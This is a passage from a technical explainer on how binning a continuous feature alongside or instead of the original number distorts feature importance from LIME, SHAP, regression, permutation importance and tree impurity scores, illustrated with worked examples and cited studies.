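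They also derived a formula for the case in which the model being explained is linear. LIME's coefficient for a feature then equals the model's own coefficient multiplied by a difference, which is the feature's average value in the person's bin minus the mean of its averages in the other bins.

Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, the model's coefficient is 1, and the person's value is 1. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The person is in the third bin, and the other three averages have a mean of −0.83, so LIME's coefficient is 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The person is now in the middle bin, whose average is 0, and the other four also average 0, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this comparison on a linear model with ten features, and going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients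 close to zero.

They object that changing the bins should not erase a feature that matters, but a small score is reasonable for a person near the middle of the range. SHAP would give this person a value of 1, the distance from the average multiplied by the coefficient, so the five-bin score is closer to SHAP's than the four-bin score. The default of four bins also puts a boundary at the median, so a person at −0.1 gets a coefficient of −3.33 and a person at 0.1 gets 3.33, although the model's predictions for them differ by only 0.2.

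Users can turn off LIME's binning. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) did so throughout the experiments in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* because binning removes information about how the prediction changes when a feature moves slightly up or down. Patel also turned it off, since otherwise LIME would have binned age in his unbinned comparison. With it off, binning age changed LIME's result for age by more than its random variation in only two of his six versions. This is weak evidence of stability because LIME was much noisier than SHAP. Two LIME runs on the same unbinned data had a median rank correlation of 0.944, compared with 0.997 for SHAP.

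When Patel turned LIME's own binning back on, the linear model fitted the forest's predictions better, and the typical share of variation it explained rose from 0.545 to 0.623. A user who judges an explanation by this figure would therefore prefer binning, which is LIME's default, even though the bins discard information.

### Where the lost importance goes

Z gained nothing when B replaced X because Z and X were independent. Most real features are correlated, and a feature correlated with X can pick up part of X's effect. Suppose that only X affects the outcome, so Y = X + noise, and that a feature W has a correlation of 0.5 with X. W could be a blood marker that rises with age but has no influence on the illness. Both X and W have mean 0 and variance 1.

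A linear model with X and W gives X a coefficient of 1 and W a coefficient of 0. W is related to Y, but only through X, and the model already has X. If the analyst uses B instead, coded as 1 and −1 so that its variance is also 1, W's coefficient rises to about 0.22. The calculation needs three correlations or covariances:

- between B and Y, 0.798
- between W and Y, 0.5
- between B and W, 0.5 × 0.798 = 0.399

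The standard formula for two features gives W a coefficient of (0.5 − 0.798 × 0.399) / (1 − 0.399²) = 0.182 / 0.841 = 0.22. B's coefficient is 0.71.

W gains this importance because it carries information about X that is missing from B. Among people above the median age, those with higher levels of the marker tend to be older, and being older raises their risk. Using W therefore improves the model's predictions, but W's importance does not show that the marker affects the illness.

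When B replaces X, W recovers only a small part of the loss. B alone explains 0.64 of the 1.00 that X explained, and B and W together explain 0.68 in a linear model. The remaining 0.32 is left unexplained, so most of X's lost importance does not appear on the chart.

The effect is larger when the bins are coarser and when X and W are more strongly correlated. If r is the correlation between X and W, and s is the share of X's explained variance that the bins keep, W's coefficient is r(1 − s)/(1 − r²s). It is zero only if the bins lose nothing or W is uncorrelated with X. At r = 0.8, the median split gives W a coefficient of 0.49.

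MacCallum and colleagues show the same thing in a sample of 100 people, constructed to have exactly the correlations they wanted. The outcome has a correlation of 0.70 with the first predictor and 0.35 with the second, and the predictors have a correlation of 0.50 with each other. Since 0.35 is 0.70 × 0.50, the first predictor accounts for the whole relationship between the second and the outcome, and regression gives them standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.00. MacCallum and colleagues then split both predictors at their medians and compared the group averages, as many psychologists do. The second predictor, which had no effect in the regression, now had a statistically significant one, with a p-value of 0.02. The share of variance explained fell from 0.50 to 0.40.

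Splitting only the predictor that matters is even worse than splitting both. In *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996) examined the same set of correlations under every combination of split and continuous variables. They measured the second predictor's apparent effect by its partial correlation with the outcome, which is the correlation that remains after linear adjustment for the first predictor. The true value is zero. Their formulas give 0.12 when both predictors are split and 0.17 when only the first is split, because the second then keeps all its information about what the split removed from the first. Splitting only the second leaves the value at zero. A model that combines age groups with continuous laboratory measurements matches the worst of these cases if age drives the outcome.

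### False positives and residual confounding

In medicine, X would often be a confounder, a variable that affects the outcome and is also related to the feature under study. Researchers include confounders in a model to remove their influence. If they bin a confounder, they remove only the influence of differences between bins. Differences within bins still affect the results, which is called residual confounding.

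Maxwell and Delaney showed in 1993 that binning two correlated predictors can greatly raise the rate of false positives. MacCallum and colleagues explain that the cause is bias in the estimates rather than sampling error. Collecting more data therefore makes the problem worse, because it makes the biased estimates more precise.

The table shows how quickly this happens in the W example if X has a correlation of 0.7 with Y, as in MacCallum and colleagues' sample. The researcher tests W at the usual 5% level after adjusting for X. The bins contain equal numbers of people, and the false-positive rates are approximate.

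| Coding of X | Coefficient of W | False-positive rate with 100 people | False-positive rate with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 bins | 0.03 | 6% | 11% |
| 5 bins | 0.07 | 8% | 41% |
| 3 bins | 0.13 | 17% | 91% |
| 2 bins | 0.22 | 38% | over 99% |

Binning into five groups, a common choice for age, looks safe in a study of 100 people but produces a false positive about 40% of the time in a study of 1,000. Austin and Brunner reported the same pattern in 2004 from simulations of logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. False positives became more frequent with larger samples, stronger correlations and fewer categories. Five categories did not solve the problem when both the sample and the correlation were large.

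Binning can also create a false interaction, where one feature seems to change the effect of another. Maxwell and Delaney found that this can happen when X has a curved effect and the analyst splits both X and a correlated feature, W, into halves. People with high W tend to have higher X even within the same half of X. Comparing the halves of X therefore covers a different part of the curve for people with high W than for people with low W, so the apparent effect of X differs between the two groups. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* argues that researchers have paid much less attention to this problem than to the loss of information. The false interaction matters for importance scores because a flexible model can learn it and credit it to both features.

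The bias can raise or lower the apparent importance of the feature under study. If researchers bin a confounder, the feature picks up some of the confounder's effect. The reverse happens when they bin the feature and leave correlated confounders continuous. *Assessing the reporting of categorised quantitative variables in observational epidemiological studies* found that 61% of the articles it reviewed on continuous exposures, such as diet or body weight, had binned the exposure. Two earlier reviews found 84% and 86%. The articles that binned the exposure adjusted for an average of ten other variables, any of which could absorb part of its effect. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* lists more false positives and more missed effects among the disadvantages of categories.

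Researchers who want to keep the categories can still remove the residual confounding by adding the continuous confounder to the model alongside them, as Frank Harrell notes in his list on the Vanderbilt Biostatistics site. In the example, putting X back next to B returns W's coefficient to exactly zero.

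## What a category can add when the original number is also in the model

Putting X back in the model removes the residual confounding because X contains all the information in B. For the same reason, B adds no information about Y once X is known. Statisticians write this as Y ⊥ B | X (Y is independent of B given X).

X, however, adds 0.36 to the explained variance of a model that already has B, because among people above the median, those with a larger X still tend to have a larger Y.

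### Correlation, duplication and one-way redundancy

Height in centimetres and height in inches, an example from Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, are exact duplicates because each determines the other. A city determines its country but not the reverse, and *AC/DC* (2018), which describes a system for training models inside a database, uses this fact. Age determines age group in the same one-way manner. Features that are merely correlated, such as age and blood pressure, overlap, but neither determines the other.

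*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can tell from the data alone which of two identical columns is the original. With a binned variable such as age group, you can tell which column was made from the other, because many ages share one group and no age belongs to two.

X and B can still each be redundant given the other for a particular outcome. Suppose the effect of X is a step at the median, so that Y = S + 0.85Z + noise, where S is B coded as −1 and +1. Then neither X nor B adds anything to the other, although the two columns are far from identical. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) therefore defines total redundancy with respect to an outcome, and has a separate, asymmetric definition for when only one variable is redundant given the other.

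### Strong and weak relevance

B predicts Y well when X is absent, so calling it irrelevant would be misleading. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, proposed two degrees of relevance for such features. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, define them in terms of the best possible classifier. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the best possible predictions worse. It is weakly relevant if removing it alone does not make them worse, but adding it to some smaller set of the other features would improve them. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

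In one puzzle, an outcome is true when exactly one of two switches is on, and the data also include a column that records the opposite of the second switch. Under a definition that counts only indispensable features as relevant, neither the second switch nor its opposite is relevant, because each can replace the other. But deleting both makes the prediction no better than a coin toss.

In the running example, X and Z are strongly relevant and B is weakly relevant. Adding B raises the explained variance from 0.72 to 1.36 if the model has only Z, but leaves it at 1.72 if the model also has X. Adding an exact copy of X would make both copies weakly relevant, because the model needs only one of them. Adding binned versions of X, however many, never makes X weakly relevant here, because X still varies within every bin and Y varies with it. But if the effect is a step at the median, X and B are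 both only weakly relevant.

Kohavi and John note a related effect of coding a four-way category as four yes-or-no columns. Any three of the columns determine the fourth, so no single column is strongly relevant, even if the analyst has deleted the original number and the category as a whole is indispensable.

### Why a correlation filter can miss the pair

Many analysts check for redundancy by computing correlations and dropping one feature from any pair above a limit such as 0.8 or 0.9. When B is a two-way split of X, X determines B completely, but their correlation can be lower than such a limit. For a normally distributed X, MacCallum and colleagues give the correlation as the height of the standard normal curve at the cut divided by √(pq), where p and q are the shares of people on either side. A median split gives 0.399/0.5 = 0.798, just under a limit of 0.8. The correlation is 0.70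 for an 80/20 split, 0.58 for 90/10 and 0.27 for 99/1.

Using more bins doesn't solve the problem if the software turns each bin into its own yes-or-no column. With five equal-sized groups, the columns for the lowest and highest groups each have an absolute correlation of 0.70 with X, the columns next to them 0.27, and the middle column zero. A filter that removes columns with an absolute correlation above 0.8 therefore keeps all five.

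The filter can also delete a feature that improves prediction. Suppose two blood-pressure readings, taken before and after treatment, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the outcome depends only on the change between them. Either reading alone explains 0.0025 of the outcome's variance, and the two together explain 0.10. Dropping one would lose 97.5% of the variance the pair explains.

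A more direct check is to sort the rows by X and see whether each category occupies its own range. Checking only that no value of X appears with two categories isn't enough, because if no two people share an exact value of X, every column passes that test, including Z. Kohavi and John describe the extreme case of a social security number, which "determines" any diagnosis in the data because each patient has a different one. A search for the smallest sufficient set of features would choose only the social security number, and the resulting model would be useless for new patients.

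### When removing the category makes predictions worse

A model sometimes performs better with both the original number and its category. This happens either because the category contains information that the number lacks, or because it lets the model express a pattern that it could not build from the number alone.

A category can help a linear model by supplying a pattern that the model cannot build from the original number. If Y = X + 0.5S + noise, the outcome jumps by 1 at the median. A straight line in X leaves 0.09 of the explainable variance uncaptured, and adding B recovers all of it. A decision tree can find the jump from X alone. B adds no information about Y here and only lets the linear model fit the jump. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the same point about squared terms, which let a linear model follow a curve but add no information to the original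 feature. A rise in error after removing a feature therefore proves a loss of information only if the type of model can express the best prediction both with and without that feature. Kohavi and John give a more extreme example, a simple classifier that needs a column of 1s because it has no other way to set its threshold.

Even without a jump, a redundant column can change a model that penalises large coefficients. Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the error it minimises. *AC/DC* drops the country terms from the error once the model has the city, but must still track their effect on the penalty. Suppose ten cities in one country all raise the prediction by 1. With only city columns, each city needs a coefficient of 1, and the penalty is 10. With a country column, the model can give the country a coefficient of 10/11 and each city 1/11, which reduces the penalty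 to 0.91. The model can therefore learn a shared effect with a smaller penalty, which may improve predictions from small samples, even though each city already determines its country.

B adds nothing when X is in the model, even if the true variable has only two values and the detail inside the bins is measurement error. Another defence of binning relies on these two assumptions, and MacCallum and colleagues consider it. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, whose readings average −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we know only that a reading is above zero, the patient has an 84% chance of being the higher type. The exact reading gives a 55% chance at 0.1 and a 99% chance at 2.5, so X is the better guide to the patient's type.

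A category can add information about Y if it comes from another measurement. Suppose the true value has variance 1 and Y rises linearly with it, with a slope of 1. X, a reading with an error variance of 0.25, explains 0.80 of that variance. Adding a median split of X explains nothing more, but adding a median split of a second, independent reading with the same error variance raises the figure to 0.83 in a linear model, because the two errors partly cancel. A weight category from ten years ago can likewise add information when today's weight is in the model. So can the upper tumour stages in the kidney-cancer model, which record growth into veins that tumour size does not reveal.

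A category can also add information by recording why a number is missing. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) explains that staff who cannot assess a heavily sedated patient should record "Unable to score due to medications", but sometimes enter 3 or 15 instead. Suppose half the patients with a stored 3 are in a coma and have a 60% risk of death, while the other half are sedated and have a 20% risk. A model given only the number would predict a 40% risk for all of them, but a category for "unable to score" would separate the two groups. If the numeric column already marks "unable to score" with a distinct value, the category repeats that information and helps only models that cannot use that value. The category may be less useful in other intensive-care units,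 or later in the same unit, because units document these cases differently and may change how they do it.

Bins chosen using the outcome can appear to improve on X in the data used to choose them, because the search for a boundary exaggerates their effect. For new patients, B is still a function of X, so it adds no information beyond X. A boundary borrowed from a much larger study could help a small one find a real jump, but this too only helps the model fit the form of the relationship. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* warns that a published "optimal" threshold may do little more than mark the middle of the population studied.

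The hardest case is a cut-off that doctors act on. Clinical cut-offs are often round numbers. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* gives the example of two intensive-care scores that both use a cut-off of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. Suppose doctors treat everyone above the median of X, and treatment lowers Y by 1. Y then drops at the median, and a straight line in X alone has a slope of 0.60 instead of 1. Adding B corrects the slope, but B still gives no information beyond X, because two patients with the same X receive the same treatment.

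When X alone determines who gets treatment, *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* calls the rule sharp. Under suitable assumptions, researchers can estimate the effect of treatment near the cut-off from the drop in the outcome there, so B's coefficient can be worth reading even though B is redundant for prediction. This does not settle whether the category itself can be a cause. Under a fuzzy rule, X only partly determines who gets treatment, so a column recording actual treatment adds information, but one recording only the patient's side of the cut-off does not. If hospitals use different cut-offs, a column recording the patient's side of the local cut-off may add information, unless the model also includes the hospital.

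### Identical predictions with different credit

When B adds no information, it might seem that a good model should ignore it. Accurate predictions do not require this. Compare two models of the running example:

X + 0.85Z

[X − 0.80 · sign(X)] + 0.80S + 0.85Z

The second model calculates the sign in the bracket from the X column, and reads S from the category column. S equals the sign of X in every row that can occur, so the two 0.80 terms cancel. For a person with X = 2.5, the bracket contributes 1.70 and the category 0.80, which together make 2.5. The models disagree only on impossible rows. With X = 1, S = −1 and Z = 0, the first predicts 1 and the second −0.6. (Shuffling creates such rows, so permutation importance gives the two models different scores.)

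The first model doesn't use the category. In the second, the category's term has a variance of 0.64, the term from the X column 0.36 and the term from Z 0.72. Ranked by these variances, X comes first in the first model and last in the second. Any number could replace 0.80 in both places. With 2, the category's term has a variance of 4. No test of accuracy on real patients can distinguish these models, however many patients it includes.

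Because the redundancy is one-way, no model can produce these predictions from B and Z alone. Any model that matches them must use X for the differences within each half, which account for 0.36 of the variance. The other 0.64 comes from the difference between the halves, which a model can get from either X or B.

Exact duplicates don't have even this limit, and Harel and colleagues use its absence to prove an impossibility result. They take two identical features that fully determine the outcome, and two perfect models that each use a different one. They then require that a feature score zero if the model ignores it, and that a perfect model give the same scores as the data. Each model ignores one of the features, so that feature's score in the data must be zero. Both features therefore score zero, even though they fully determine the outcome. In a noise-free version of the running example,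 the same reasoning forces only B to zero, because no perfect model can ignore X.

How credit is divided then depends on how the analyst trains the model. Harel and colleagues note that ridge regression gives two identical features equal weight, while the lasso, which penalises the absolute sizes of coefficients, puts all the weight on one. But the lasso's penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5, so the software's search procedure determines which of these splits results.

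## Permutation importance when both versions are in the model

Permutation importance scores a model after training. When several functions predict equally well, the scores therefore describe whichever one the training happened to produce. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, but it works with any model:

1. Train the model and leave it fixed from then on.
2. Measure its error on a set of data, preferably data left out of the training.
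3. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each row gets the value from a randomly chosen row. Leave the other columns alone.
4. Run the model on the altered data and measure the error again. The rise in error is the feature's score.
5. Restore the column, average over several shuffles, and move on to the next feature.

For forests, Breiman tested each tree on the rows left out of its own training and averaged the results over the trees.

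Step 3 breaks the link between the feature and the outcome, as intended, but it also breaks the feature's links with all the other features. When the other features include its own binned version, breaking that link has a large effect on the scores.

### What the score measures

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived the score for additive models, whose predictions are sums of terms with one feature in each. Suppose the model is the best possible one, so that its only errors are noise. After feature j is shuffled, a row holds another person's value, Xⱼ′. The terms for the other features have not changed, so the error in that row is

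noise + fⱼ(Xⱼ) − fⱼ(Xⱼ′)

where fⱼ is the feature's term. The noise is unrelated to the features, so the mean squared error rises by the average of the squared difference between the two terms. Xⱼ and Xⱼ′ are independent draws from the same distribution, which makes that average twice the variance of the term:

importance of feature j = 2 × variance of fⱼ(Xⱼ)

In the running example, the terms are X and 0.85Z, which gives the scores of 2.00 and 1.45. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that the factor of two also holds for a perfect predictor with interactions. If the features are independent, the score is twice the variance that remains once all the other features are fixed.

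The formula doesn't include the correlation between features, so correlation affects an additive model's scores only by changing the terms the model learns.

### Correlated features and copies

Gregorutti and colleagues then took two equally useful features. Each has variance 1 and covariance τ with the outcome, and their correlation with each other is c. By symmetry, the best linear model gives both the same coefficient, α. Each feature must have the same covariance with the prediction as with the outcome, so α + cα = τ, and α = τ/(1 + c). The importance of each feature is therefore

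2(τ/(1 + c))²

When the features are uncorrelated, the permutation importance is 2τ². As they become identical, the coefficient halves and the importance falls to a quarter, τ²/2. When one feature is shuffled, the model can still get most of the information from the other.

The two scores now add up to τ², half of what either feature would score if it were alone in the model. This sum is also a quarter of the combined score of two uncorrelated features. Part of that drop is real, because two copies explain only half as much variance as two uncorrelated features. The rest comes from splitting one effect between two columns.

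With exact copies, any two coefficients that add up to τ predict equally well, so the equal split is only one possibility. If one coefficient is zero, the other copy has the full importance of 2τ². *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes as an axiom that merging two redundant features should leave the explanation unchanged. For example, recording temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor looks important. Permutation importance violates this axiom whenever the model uses both columns.

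Adding more copies lowers each score further. For p equally correlated features, each one's importance is 2(τ/(1 − c + pc))², which approaches 2τ²/p² as the features become identical. Five near-identical columns would each score about 4% of what a single column would score alone, or 20% in total. Gregorutti and colleagues compared the formula with importance scores from forests of 1,000 trees, using τ = 0.7, c = 0.5 and between 2 and 62 features. The scores followed the predicted curve, which falls from 0.44 to 0.001 over that range.

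This dilution can make every feature in an accurate model look useless. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a random forest to tell malignant breast tumours from benign ones. The forest classifies about 97% of new cases correctly, but shuffling any one feature lowers accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, and on new data the changes look like chance. The features include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, so shuffling the radius leaves two close substitutes in place.

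A feature that carries information can still score low if the model has a substitute for it. These scores therefore don't have to contradict the high accuracy, although the documentation calls them a contradiction. Measuring importance by accuracy also keeps the scores low. As Gregorutti and colleagues point out for classification, a shuffled value counts only if it changes the predicted class, so a large change in a patient's predicted risk may not register.

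The demonstration handles this by grouping the features by rank correlation, keeping one from each group and retraining the model, and accuracy stays at 0.97. The code keeps whichever feature comes first in each group, which does little harm when the features are nearly equivalent. This is a poor rule for a numeric variable and its binned version, because if the age-group column comes before age, the code may drop age.

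Negative correlation raises the scores. At c = −0.5, the two equally useful features each score 8τ², four times their uncorrelated score. Gregorutti and colleagues call this surprising and explain that the model needs both features because they vary in opposite directions.

In the blood-pressure example from the previous section, the model subtracts one reading from the other, with coefficients of 1 and −1. Each reading has variance 1 and therefore scores 2.00, twenty times the 0.10 of variance that the pair explains. The scores are this high because shuffling replaces a patient's first reading with another patient's, and the difference between two patients is usually much larger than one patient's change. Reversing the sign of the first reading changes the correlation from 0.95 to −0.95 but leaves the scores at 2.00.

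Reversing the code of a binned column, so that 1 means "younger" instead of "older", does not have this effect. It also reverses the column's relation to the outcome, and the variance of the column's term stays the same.

### One set of predictions, many rankings

The general rule applies to X and B, but the formula for equally useful features does not, because X and B are not interchangeable in the way that two copies are. The previous section gave two functions that make the same predictions for every possible person. The first is X + 0.85Z. The second subtracts 0.80 times the sign of X from the X term and adds it back through the category.

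In the first function, X scores 2.00 and B scores 0. In the second, X scores 0.73 and B scores 1.27, which are twice the variances of their terms. Z scores 1.45 in both functions, so it ranks behind X in the first and highest in the second.

A single row shows why X's score drops. Both functions predict 2.5 for a person with X = 2.5 and Z = 0. If the shuffle replaces this person's X with −0.5, the first function predicts −0.5, but the second predicts 1.10 because the category still records that the person is above the median.

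Moving other amounts from X to the category gives other scores:

| Amount moved to the category | X | B | X and B added | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 1.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 2.00 | 3.62 | 8.00 | 11.62 | 1.45 |

Z ranks first whenever the amount is between about 0.20 and 0.85. At 0.40, the scores for X and B add up to less than Z's, although X alone explains more variance than Z. Adding them therefore does not recover the importance of the underlying quantity. The sum happens to be 2.00 in the second function because the category's term and what remains of the X term are uncorrelated.

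These differences matter when researchers use the scores to choose features, as in the liver and kidney studies described earlier. Gregorutti and colleagues compared two selection methods. One ranks the features once and removes them in order, starting with the lowest-ranked. The other, recursive feature elimination, retrains the model and recalculates the scores after each removal.

They illustrate the difference with six features. Two each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The other four are independent and each have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives each correlated feature a score of 0.27 and each independent feature a score of 0.72, so the fixed ranking puts the two most informative features last. Recursive elimination eventually removes one of the correlated features. The other's score then rises to 0.98, and it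 ranks first.

Recalculating the scores helps here because it doesn't matter much which of the two features is removed, but with X and B it matters a lot. If the model has learned the first function, recursive elimination removes B and loses nothing. If it has learned the second, X has the lowest score and is removed first. The explained variance then falls from 1.72 to 1.36, and retraining cannot recover the loss. An analyst would notice this by checking the error after each removal, but not by looking only at the ranking.

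### Rows that cannot exist

Shuffling age but not age group can produce a row with an age of 70 and an age group of 18 to 30. If there are k groups of equal size, the new age falls in the recorded group with probability 1/k, so the share of shuffled rows with an age outside their recorded group is 1 − 1/k. That is 50% with two groups, 80% with five and 90% with ten. With unequal groups, the share is 1 minus the sum of the squared group proportions, or 18% for a 90/10 split. Shuffling age group but not age gives the same shares.

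When software codes five equal groups as five yes-or-no columns, shuffling just one column puts 32% of people in either two groups or none.

In the running example, half the rows are impossible after a shuffle of X or B. Averaging the rise in squared error separately over the two kinds of row gives:

| Feature shuffled | Possible rows | Impossible rows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, first function | 0.73 | 3.27 | 2.00 |
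| X, second function | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| B, first function | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second function | 0 | 2.55 | 1.27 |

The two functions have identical scores on the possible rows. B's score comes entirely from impossible rows, because any change to a person's category contradicts their X.

A feature can have a nonzero importance even in a model that makes the same prediction for every real person. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) gives an example with three yes-or-no features in which one combination (yes, yes, no) cannot occur. One of its functions equals 1 for that combination and 0 for all the others. If the true outcome is always 0 and the seven possible combinations are equally common, shuffling any one of the three features creates the impossible combination in 3 rows out of 49, which gives each feature an importance of 0.06.

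### The extrapolation argument

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue that permutation importance can be highly misleading when features depend on each other. Shuffling moves rows into regions with little or no training data, so the score partly measures how a flexible model extrapolates there. In their example, a model includes sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

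In the main simulation by Hooker and colleagues, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each have a weight of 1, and two of the others have weights of 1.2 and 1.5. With independent features and 2,000 rows, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the features correctly. They then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The linear models still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. When the correlation was weak, larger samples removed the distortion.

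They traced the error in forests using a simpler case, in which only the first of two correlated features affects the outcome. The data lie along a diagonal band, since high values of one feature go with high values of the other. Inside the band, the forest learned that the second feature was irrelevant. In the empty corners, each tree predicted an average from one end of the band or the other, depending on which feature it had split on. Shuffling the second feature moves many rows into those corners and changes their predictions, so the feature gets a positive score even though it doesn't affect the outcome. Neural networks' predictions in the corners instead varied widely from one trained network to the next.

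Gregorutti and colleagues found that correlation lowers the scores. Their finding differs from that of Hooker and colleagues because the two studies hold different things fixed. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each feature's covariance with the outcome, so the coefficients shrink as the correlation rises. Hooker and colleagues fix the coefficients, so the correct scores do not change with the correlation, and they find that forests and neural networks give scores above the correct ones. A real pair of features may show both effects, and the net result is hard to predict.

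Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat extrapolation as a problem of estimation. They show that if the score used the best possible predictor instead of a fitted model, it would be zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to the others. They also argue that trained models tend to ignore such features, and support this with experiments on many kinds of model. Their defence is reasonable for features that are merely correlated, because with enough data a model can learn even the regions where observations are rare. It fails for X and B, which their assumptions exclude. No dataset can contain a person whose category contradicts their X, so the best predictor has no definite value for such combinations. Both functions are best predictors, but one gives B a score of 0 and the other 1.27.

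The usual remedies are to shuffle only among similar rows, shuffle related features together, or retrain without the feature, and each changes what the score measures.

### Scores as a description of the model

A score that depends on impossible rows can still describe a model accurately. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this when they distinguish their aim, learning about the true relationship, from a "model audit", which only summarises how a fixed model behaves. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, take the audit approach. They treat the fitted function as given, and if it is a poor model, they consider that a problem with the model rather than the score. For an additive model, they want a feature's importance to equal the variance of its own term, which is half the permutation score.

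On this view, B's score of 1.27 in the second function is correct, because the function does use the category. This can matter in practice because errors sometimes produce rows where X and B disagree, which should be impossible. Suppose a clinic updates each patient's age at every visit but keeps the age group from enrolment. A patient whose X has risen to 0.1, just above the median, still has the lower category. With Z = 0, the first function predicts 0.1 and the second predicts −1.5. Only the second model is vulnerable to this mistake, and B's permutation score reveals a vulnerability that no test on consistent records could detect.

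The same score is poor evidence about how much age matters to the illness, because that is the same whichever function the model learned.

Zhu and Apley do not defend shuffling itself. They also want scores to avoid extrapolation and to be zero for any feature the function does not contain. For X and B, these goals conflict. The two functions agree on every possible row, so a score that uses only possible rows must be the same for both. But B should score 0 in the first function, which does not contain it, and the variance of B's term in the second is 0.64. So any score for such a pair must either use predictions for people who cannot exist or ignore the difference between the two functions.

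## Tree-based importance, regression coefficients and unstable rankings

Impurity importance doesn't shuffle values, so impossible rows cannot affect it. But it assigns each reduction in error to the feature used for the split, so the scores of X and B depend on which of them the tree uses first.

Suppose an analyst with plenty of data grows a large tree on X and B alone. The best first split of X is at its median, which explains 64% of the variance. B's only possible split divides people in exactly the same way, so the two tie.

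If the software picks B for the tied split, B is constant within each branch and the tree cannot use it again. B scores 0.64, and X scores the remaining 0.36 from later splits within each half. If the software picks X, B is again constant within each branch, so B scores 0 and X scores 1.00. The two trees make the same predictions. If the software breaks ties evenly at random, the average scores are 0.68 for X and 0.32 for B, which are also their Shapley values for explained variance.

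Adding Z to the data doesn't change these figures. Z's best first split explains only 0.46, so the first split is still on X or B. But Z scores 0.72, above X's average of 0.68. In the trees that split on B first, X drops from first place to last.

The scores for X and B always add up to 1.00 here, whichever the tree uses for the first split, unlike their permutation scores. If the effect of X is a step at the median, the variable used for that split gets the whole 1.00, because X has no further effect within either half. With five equal groups coded 1 to 5, X and the category don't tie, because the category has no boundary at the median. The category's best split explains 0.62, less than X's best split, so the tree uses X.

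### Why features with many split points score higher

Exact ties are rare in real samples. Noise usually moves the best split of X slightly to one side of the median. Since the tree could also have split X exactly where B splits, the best split of X is never worse than B's on the training data, and it is usually a little better. A tree that compares every feature at every split will therefore nearly always choose X and leave B with almost nothing. (Programs that first sort X into a few hundred ranges may lack B's exact boundary, and then B can win.)

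A useless feature also looks more important when it has many possible splits. In a sample of 1,000 people, splitting on a useless yes-or-no feature reduces the error by about 0.1% on average, by chance. A continuous feature offers up to 999 splits, and the tree uses the best. Even with ten independent splits to choose from, the best reduces the error about 3.8 times as much on average as a single split. This is the same search effect that exaggerated the "optimal" cut-points described earlier.

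In *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, Zhou and Hooker (2020) tested this with five useless features. One was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 equally common categories. The outcome was random, either a coin toss or a normally distributed number. They drew 1,000 rows, trained a forest of 100 trees, and repeated both steps 100 times.

All five features received positive importance, and the categorical ones scored higher the more categories they had. The continuous feature often ranked first when the outcome was a number, but the feature with 20 categories ranked above it when the outcome was a coin toss and each category had its own yes-or-no column. When the categories were stored as ordered codes, which allow fewer splits, the continuous feature always ranked first.

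A real effect has to be fairly strong to overcome this bias. When Zhou and Hooker gave the two-category feature an effect on the numerical outcome, it ranked first only when the average outcomes of its two groups differed by more than about 0.6 standard deviations of the noise, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29.

Deeper trees make the bias worse. In another test with ten features, the only informative feature was a yes-or-no feature with a weak effect. Its average rank was about 4 in trees three levels deep, but it came last in all 100 repetitions in trees ten levels deep. A tree can split on a yes-or-no feature only once along any path, whereas it can split on a feature with many values at every level, and each split can add to that feature's importance by chance.

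Binning therefore lowers impurity importance in two ways. B loses 36% of the variance X explained, and it competes with continuous features such as Z, which gain more importance by chance. The second effect is largest in small, noisy samples with deep trees. When Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to the UCI Adult census data, it ranked third of 14 features, many of them categorical.

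The correction uses rows left out of a tree's training data. For a numerical outcome, it adds the reduction in error on those rows, which is negative if the error rises, to the reduction on the training rows. A useless split raises the error on new rows by as much, on average, as it lowers it on the training rows, so the sum averages zero. With the corrected score, the informative feature had an average rank between 1.4 and 1.7, and the random column scored close to zero.

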